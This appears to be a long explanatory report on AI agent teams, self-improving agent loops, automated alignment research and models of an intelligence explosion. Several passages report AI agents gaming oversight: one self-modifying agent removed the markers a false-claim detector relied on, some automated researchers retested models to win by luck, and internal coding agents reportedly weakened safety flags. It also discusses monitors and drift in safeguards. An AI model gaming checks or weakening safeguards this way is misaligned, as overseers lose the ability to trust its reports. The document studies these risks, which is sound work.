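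Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that large numbers of agents add much more speed than intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that research will keep accelerating as more agents are added. In the experiments Naam examined, gains on harder problems shrank quickly as the number of agents grew, and sometimes seemed to stop. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds much better ways to divide the work.

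Naam's charts compare curves from experiments with those the forecasts assume. On each curve, the improvement from one agent to ten counts as one unit. This makes the shapes easy to compare but hides the size of the gain, so a task where ten agents doubled the score looks the same as one where they raised it by 1%. The first chart goes up to 100 agents and the second to a billion, which is far beyond any experiment. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than would be ideal.

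When copies work separately and only the best attempt is kept, the arithmetic supports Naam. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a billion is on average only about 6 standard deviations above the mean, about four times the gain from taking the best of ten.

Copies that share their findings can do better than copies that work separately. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared folder and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of *k* agents solved as many tasks as 4*k* separate agents, and its advantage grew with team size. If quadrupling the number of separate copies adds little, a constant fourfold advantage is also worth little, but one that keeps growing could be worth much more. Park and colleagues also found that a team could reliably solve a task that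 no single agent could.

Their teams also beat human records. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best of four separate agents needed 3,160 bytes, and the smallest known human solution is 2,461 bytes. But the teams were small, and even the most successful one solved only about 8% of the tasks on ARC-AGI-3. Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when compute is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

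The large mathematical projects of 2026 are harder to interpret. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would take about 82 years to write the 130 billion tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, so without a large team of copies the proof would not have appeared this decade. At this scale, speed can determine whether anyone solves a problem at all. Naam could reply that one copy might still have found the proof in 82 years. Nobody can run that comparison, and OpenAI also changed the model and redirected the agents during the work.

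Epoch AI offers another reply to Naam, arguing that parallel copies help with harder tasks as well as saving time, partly because they can test different solutions. Its main example is Anthropic's research tool, though that tool used far more tokens than a single agent. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, questions how much Naam's argument matters while models keep improving.

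Others expect superintelligence to come from large societies of agents, because human intelligence is already largely collective. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* objects that groups of people also produce collective stupidity, and that AI societies may not resemble human ones. Controlled experiments with hundreds of communicating agents would be better evidence than an analogy with human groups. Naam is probably right about copies that work separately, but so far there is too little evidence to conclude the same about teams that share findings.

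### Choosing the number of copies

Almost any number of copies can help check 50,000 old contracts for one unusual clause, because no copy needs to know what the others found and a lawyer can check a sample of the results. The parts of a large Lean proof depend on each other more, but a team can still divide the work because Lean can check each part separately. A small program whose parts all use the same data is usually better left to one agent. If the program grows, that agent can decide how the parts will connect before giving any of them to helpers.

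On a hard task, improving the single agent is usually worth trying first. The operator can tell it to test its work more thoroughly, restart it with an empty context when progress slows, or switch to a better model. If it still fails, a small team is worth trying, as long as the operator can measure progress. When the work divides well, an operator may also want a team just to save time. A company that loses money every hour until a program works may pay three times as much to have it sooner.

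## Can an AI improve itself by testing modified copies?

An operator can search for a better agent by testing modified copies of an existing one. The agent proposes a change to a copy of itself, a program makes the change and tests the new version, and the operator keeps it if it scores higher than the old one. The higher-scoring version becomes the starting point for the next change. Researchers call this evolutionary search when the operator keeps many versions and builds new ones from several of them.

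An operator can keep the original model on disk and test a hundred changed versions against it at the same time. People can't do this with themselves. Someone who tries a new way of working has no unchanged copy to compare with, and can't return to exactly how they were if the experiment goes badly.

The loop is self-improvement in the full sense only if the improved version also proposes the next change. Many of the systems below instead use one model to improve a different one.

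### What a change costs and how long it takes

Changing an agent's instructions or tools is easiest. Lyu and colleagues made their single agent more thorough with one sentence of instructions, which took moments to write and applied to the next copy they started. Testing takes up nearly all the time needed for such a change, since one run on their harder benchmark took about 40 minutes.

An agent can also rewrite its own code, meaning the program that calls the model and controls which tools it has, what goes into its context and what happens after an error. This is still quick, though a bad edit can produce a version that doesn't run.

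Changing a model's weights takes further training, often called fine-tuning. This can take half an hour on one chip for a small model and far more chip time for a large one. Copies that are already running keep the old weights.

The slowest change is to the recipe for the next model, such as its training data or the way its weights are connected. Each new recipe requires training a new model, which can take months. Researchers therefore try recipes on small models first and have to guess whether a gain will carry over to a model hundreds of times larger.

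### The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The experiment started with a simple coding agent and kept its model's weights fixed. In each round, a program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent read records of its failures, chose an improvement and edited its own code. The new version attempted a set of programming tasks, and it joined the archive if it could still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on problems from SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the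 best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and pick one. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only the best agent so far would have discarded them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 a round.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loop to programs. People supply a program and a way to score it, Gemini models propose edits, and the best versions become the basis for more edits. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, known since 1969, needed 49. The system also improved a rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's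 worldwide computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a program used in training Gemini by 23%, so Gemini models helped train their successors faster. But that program was a small part of the work, and total training time fell by only 1%, or about a day on a three-month run.

### Agents that train other models

By 2026, agents were running training experiments with little or no human help. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

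In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker one to supervise it. A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the training experiments.

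A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

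An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program tested it. Each new attempt started with an empty context and a file of notes on what the agent had already tried.

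A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. If the untrained model scored 60% and the trained one 90%, the method had closed 75% of the gap. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a combined score of 40% rather than 57%.

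The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

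The comparison favored the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. It still shows the value of cheap trials. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Sharing results probably helped. In a test on sycophancy, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's findings, and the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The comparison uses only one run of each setup.

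These agents improved models much weaker than themselves. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

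### How much research agents do at OpenAI

Fixing a known failure on a small model is easier to automate than AI research as a whole. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide that research into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and choosing experiments, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code and monitoring training runs. Their July 2025 workshop suggested that agents were most useful for engineering.

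In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without help. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

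| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Both kinds of work are engineering, so Toner and colleagues' division doesn't predict well which tasks agents can do.

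A 46% success rate is useful to a researcher who can step in, but a loop that runs by itself needs a higher one. If an improvement requires four such tasks in a row, and success on each is independent, agents complete all four unaided less than 5% of the time. The September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI warned that part of the rise could come from researchers choosing better tasks to give agents. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task, making a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on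 a task with an easily measured result, and a person took part throughout.

In the September report, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. That may be changing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment.

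Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself, and uses OpenAI's data to show how little the extra AI activity achieves. According to Naam, token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, which would mean that tokens per experiment rose almost 80-fold.

The September report's text gives neither number, so Naam may have taken them from its charts. The text does support the general pattern, since it reports that agent use grew very fast in 2026 and that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since records began in January 2025. OpenAI adds that its computing power had also grown a lot, so even the 1.6-fold increase may not be entirely due to agents.

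But the ratio is a poor measure of waste. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, so a huge increase may start from a small base. Agents also use tokens for work that doesn't add experiments, such as answering technical questions and looking for faults in training runs. The number of experiments also doesn't reflect any improvement in their quality. Naam's figures are good evidence that experiments don't increase in proportion to tokens, but much weaker evidence about how fast the models improve.

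### When the best score is only the luckiest

Suppose an operator tests 100 modified copies that are all as good as the original, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. As with best-of-*n*, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 5 points better than it is. With 1,000 copies, it looks about 6.5 points better.

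A standard deviation of 2 points is fairly precise. On a test of *n* tasks that a model either passes or fails, with about half passed, chance gives the score a standard deviation of about 50/√*n* percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes 625 tasks, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' safety benchmarks averaged around 200 examples each, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

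Usually some versions really are better than others. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck still has one of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, and the highest of 100 scores is typically about 5.6 points above average. On average only a fifth of that lead is real, because true quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores (1 out of 5). The search still finds an improvement of about 1.1 points, but reporting it as 5.6 would overstate it fivefold.

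Lucky scores also slow down later rounds. If the current best version scored 5 points too high by luck, a new version that is truly 2 points better has only about a 7% chance of beating it. Retesting the current best version in each round would remove this obstacle but require more testing.

Some of the automated researchers deliberately exploited luck. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent retested the same model, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was the method the study reported.

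The usual remedy is to test the winner on something that wasn't used to choose it. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose among the leading methods using scores on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. They then ran Petri, a tool that uses an AI to invent conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and models trained with the chosen methods still did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. The size of the agents' lead over the human researchers is less certain, because the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

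### Choosing which changes to try

When a trial takes half an hour on one chip, agents can test a mediocre idea without first debating it. But a developer can't test 150 recipes that each need months of training. Somebody has to choose a few, and the agents are much worse at choosing than at running the trials.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would give a score with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance. It is also the highest of several models' scores, so it is probably inflated a little by luck.

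Newer models haven't done better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) and found that two other recent models scored near chance.

Small differences in a judge's accuracy compound over several choices. Suppose eight proposals compete in a three-round knockout tournament. If the judge has a 60% chance of picking the best proposal in each round, that proposal wins the tournament 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% if coin tosses decide. At 77%, it wins 46% of the time. However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows how often the experts' preferred proposal would have produced the better research.

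### Does a modified copy keep the original's safety properties?

Unlike an exact copy, a modified copy may have different dispositions from the original. Selecting modified copies by their test scores can remove a safeguard that the score doesn't reward. For example, suppose a coding agent asks permission before deleting files. If the test has a time limit and nobody is there to answer, versions that don't ask will finish more tasks and be selected.

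A change to code can defeat a safety check without changing the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers in its records that the detector used to spot false claims. The researchers caught this because they had kept a history of every change. More recently, according to EconoTimes, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

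Training a model to fix one failure can worsen its behaviour in other ways. So when Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues measured all ten failures together and rejected any method that clearly worsened one. They also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more likely to notice that it was being tested. Without this last check, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have scored highly.

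Such checks miss moderate losses. In the main experiments, a method failed the check on general ability only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The best methods all passed, but the models' scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it probably doesn't explain all ten.

In a repeated loop, small losses can also build up. If each version scores 2 points lower than its parent on a safety test, a check that compares only those two and allows a 2-point drop will pass every version. The tenth will then score 20 points below the original. Comparing each version with the original prevents this, as long as the test can detect the loss. Rare failures are harder to catch. If a change raises the rate of a dangerous action from 1 in 1,000 cases to 1 in 100, a test with 200 cases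 still has a 13% chance of finding none.

A new recipe gives the least assurance, because the developer has to train a new model and establish its safety again. Even a successful repair may not last. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, which a developer would normally do next.

People could in principle review every change, but Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can understand and to leave less time to read them. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues made review easier by requiring each agent to write its short paper before seeing any results and having a second monitor check that the code matched the paper. They also kept the final tests on a part of the computer that the agents couldn't reach, a precaution that matters more as agents get better at finding ways around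 a test.

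## Would more AI researchers make AI progress accelerate?

A change that halves the computing power needed to run a model lets a developer run twice as many copies on the same chips. If those copies do AI research, they may find the next improvement sooner, which would let the developer run still more copies. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. They focus on software because a developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

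Extra researchers can speed up progress without making it accelerate, which would require it to keep getting faster. If automation makes research five times as fast and it stays at that speed, the next five years of progress take one year, and so do the five after that.

### A model with two exponents

Most forecasts adapt a model that economists use for technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In symbols,

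growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *A* is the quality of the software, *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The growth rate is a percentage, so a steady rate means that *A* doubles at regular intervals.

The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only ten times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached milestones sooner than one did, but at about three times the cost. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, once the software is twice as good, the same researchers can improve it only half as fast in percentage terms.

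A company that employs people can increase *L* only by hiring. If the researchers are copies on a fixed set of chips, *L* rises with *A*, since software that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many copies. Putting *A* in place of *L* makes the growth rate proportional to

*A*^(λ − β).

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling lowers it by about 13%.

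Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simpler illustration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time |
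|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers needed for each step triples, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If it rises by only half, the steps get shorter so quickly that their total time never exceeds eight months. The model predicts infinite efficiency at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal one, because physical limits would stop the process first. The formula may still describe a long stretch of progress before then.

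### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β, usually called *r*, by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson put the typical efficiency gain at 28% a year and workforce growth at roughly 7%, which gives an *r* of about 4 and means that λ is greater than β. They also collected estimates for particular fields.

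| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better tools for agents and entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power, which researchers on fixed hardware would lack. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published the same month, put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human choices. It put the chance of acceleration at about 90% if AI also designed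 the chips and robots built them.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9 in three fields of AI. The uncertainty ranges are wide and include values below 1 in two of the fields. Chan and colleagues take the averages, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. With full automation and no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

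A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. One possible reason is that computing power was also growing, and the estimate attributes some of its effect to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make the estimate of *r* too high.

λ also affects the forecast when *r* stays the same, because the ratio of the exponents determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between them determines how quickly. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still about 1.4, β is 0.36, and the same calculation gives nearly four years instead of a year and a half. Software would also have to become about 15 million times better before progress was ten times as fast, instead of about 360 times better as in the original calculation. *r* is much less likely to stay above 1 over so large a range.

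However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when a huge number of copies joins a few thousand human researchers. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that such a jump could cut the time for software to double from about six months to one or two. Even with an *r* of 0.7, at which progress slows over time, starting at one month per doubling would make software about 30 times better in just under a year.

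The model may also underestimate the effect of better AI, because it mostly counts researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, making each copy more capable could matter more than just making copies cheaper.

### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so they need computing power as well as labour. Running more copies of an AI system on a fixed set of chips adds labour but leaves fewer chips for experiments.

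Suppose research effort equals *L*^(1/3) × *K*^(2/3), where *L* is labour, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, and the exponents are only illustrative. Doubling both inputs doubles the effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 26%. With *K* fixed, *r* falls to a third of its value, so the newer estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6 and progress slows down. The loop is even weaker if experiments and labour can hardly replace each other.

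In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how four leading AI developers divided their resources between staff and chips as relative prices changed. When they counted all research computing power, labour appeared to substitute easily for it, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they counted only how many experiments a developer could run near the size of its largest models, labour and experiments appeared to be needed in nearly fixed proportions, in which case extra researchers would soon run out of experiments. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate much of the data, and their results depend more on the choice between these two ways of counting than on the data.

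Better software may not solve the problem, even though it reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. If training becomes ten times as efficient, each of those experiments needs a tenth as much computing power. But the developer will probably also use the gain to train a model that would once have taken ten times the computing power. An experiment at a tenth of that new scale needs as much as the old ones did, so the developer can still run only ten.

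Optimists reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With plentiful AI labour, labs could also choose experiments more carefully, find mistakes before a run starts and stop a run once its result is clear. Some research, such as work on instructions and tools, needs few chips.

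However, small experiments can mislead. According to Chan and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is high but fairly small gains when it is low. They consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed and want more data from the companies.

### A ceiling on useful parallel work

The standard model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. With a λ of 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast, so a decade of research would take about five minutes.

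In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds it implausible that more AI researchers would make AI progress accelerate. The paper gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Adding engineers can't remove this wait unless they have a simulator good enough to test many changes at once.

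Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for running teams of agents is one example. At any moment, this technology limits how much research effort a project can use. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

Serial steps and the need for coordination both limit how much parallel work can speed up AI research. Training runs and experiments include steps that must happen in order, and extra chips don't shorten that sequence. A developer couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even a model with 10 trillion weights that could each only be 0 or 1 would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Coordination is a limit because a million researchers are useful only if they can find a million different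 useful things to do and learn from each other's results.

What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the amount of research effort, the standard model's prediction holds.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself improves, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

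Suppose a laboratory already has as many researchers as it can use, and the number of copies then doubles ten times, to about 1,000 times as many. If the ceiling on how many it can use rises by 40% with each doubling, the ceiling ends up only about 29 times as high. With a λ of 0.5, research would go 32 times as fast under the standard model, but only about 5 times as fast with the ceiling.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Copies should be easier to coordinate than people, so switching from people to copies could raise the ceiling a great deal, but perhaps only once. Trammell also thinks that the ceiling has usually risen fast enough in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly. This is a reason to be careful with historical estimates of *r*, which come from a period when the ceiling may hardly have mattered.

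Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before added agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The experiment would have to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem, since a larger team will also reach the harder improvements sooner. The team experiments described earlier measured something similar, but mostly on puzzles and programming tasks rather than AI research.

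### Faster researchers and more researchers

A limit on the number of researchers matters less if each one also works faster. An online post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, illustrates this with three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
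|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Typical of a leading AI company today | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |

NormalCorp resembles a near-future AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time each calendar year.

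Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp, even with the same computing power. The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total output. If having less time and fewer staff slows progress that much, having more of both should speed it up by a similar amount, so AutomatedCorp should make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp. The post's best guess is about 20 times.

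The comparison assumes a λ of about 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000 workers, so 50 times as many workers do only about three times as much useful work. Extra speed, which gives each researcher 50 times as much working time, avoids this loss because a researcher can finish one line of thought and use the result in the next. If the extra time counts in full, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much useful labour as NormalCorp, before counting its greater talent. The guess of 20 is far lower, presumably because the total computing power is the same.

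Losing labour may also slow AI progress far more than gaining it would speed progress up. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases the harvest. Today's AI companies may already have about the right number of researchers for their chips. The post counters that today's balance between labour and chips isn't special, because the computing power used in AI research has grown about ten-million-fold since 2012.

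A commenter objected that the number of experiments on models near the size of the largest ones did not grow in that way and might be the real bottleneck. The commenter also doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a final model a thousand times smaller and run many experiments on models near that size. It would give up roughly four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if its research then went much faster.

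Fast researchers still have to wait for a new model to finish training. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and proves that a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each new model takes three months, there are only four generations a year, however large each improvement is. Progress could still be faster than exponential if the improvements kept growing. So in Ord's mathematical model, a minimum training time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but not progress too fast for people to keep up with.

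Developers could shorten the time between model generations. Eth and Davidson suggest that a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. A developer can also improve an existing model's tools or fine-tune it instead of training a new one. Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum eventually, which would probably end rapid acceleration.

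### What AI companies report

AI does a fast-growing share of the work, according to companies' figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person had risen eightfold. On a broader measure cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Simon Willison (2026).

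None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a book chapter on the economics of automated research, explains that the two can differ because the tasks left to people can limit the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, if agents did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. That speedup could easily go unnoticed among changes in staff, chips and luck.

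In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

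A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the models keep improving at the same rate. A measured index is better evidence about acceleration than an interview remark, though the company's index may not capture everything that matters.

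Disagreements like this are partly about definitions. In a note on a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven economists, METR (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to further improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth or to work without people. The paper considers bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

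Some forecasts are bolder. A simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reached a singularity within six years with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy. Other researchers doubt the growth assumptions behind such models, or question how much an increase in intelligence would achieve in practice. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several critiques of both kinds.

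The steady rise in Google DeepMind's index is evidence against claims that an explosion had already begun there by October 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if people no longer had to direct most of the work, because the models that predict an explosion mostly assume full or nearly full automation. If agents took over nearly all of the research and the index still rose at its old rate, the sceptics would have much stronger evidence. Outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running agents to tell which bottleneck was limiting progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report those figures.

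## Do copies make the same mistakes, and can one check another?

As agents do more research, people have less time to check each result, so other agents do some of the checking. The checker is often a copy of the model that did the work. For example, when Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 do safety research, another copy monitored them for cheating. This is useful only if the checker can notice faults that the worker missed.

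### Why different contexts don't prevent shared mistakes

A copy's context contains the facts of its own case, but its weights determine how it interprets them. Suppose a model has learned a wrong rule about when a tenant's notice period begins. A law firm that gives 1,000 leases to 1,000 copies will get a wrong date on every lease where the rule applies, although no two copies have read the same lease. A thousand lawyers would make mistakes too, but most of them would be different mistakes. (Once somebody has found the copies' mistake, the firm may be able to correct it everywhere with one line of instructions.)

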